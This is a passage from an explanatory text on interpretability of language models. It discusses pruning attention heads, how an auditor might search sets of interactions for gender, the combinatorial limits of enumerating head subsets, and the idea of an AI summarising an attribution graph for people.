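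In the pruning experiment with attention heads, Butler and colleagues also gave the list of interactions to a program, which chose the heads to keep by optimisation. Similarly, an auditor could have a program search a long list of minimal sufficient sets for any that include gender. In both cases, somebody has decided in advance what the program should look for. Even for a program, the list has to be short enough to compute. A computer can store a number for each of the 67 million subsets of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but not for each of the 8 × 10^28 subsets of 96 heads.

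This doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to know why, or a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. Ameisen and colleagues mention that in future it may be enough for features to be interpretable to an AI instead of a person. An AI could then read the whole graph and answer questions about it, but it would still have to choose what to leave out when a person asked for an overview.
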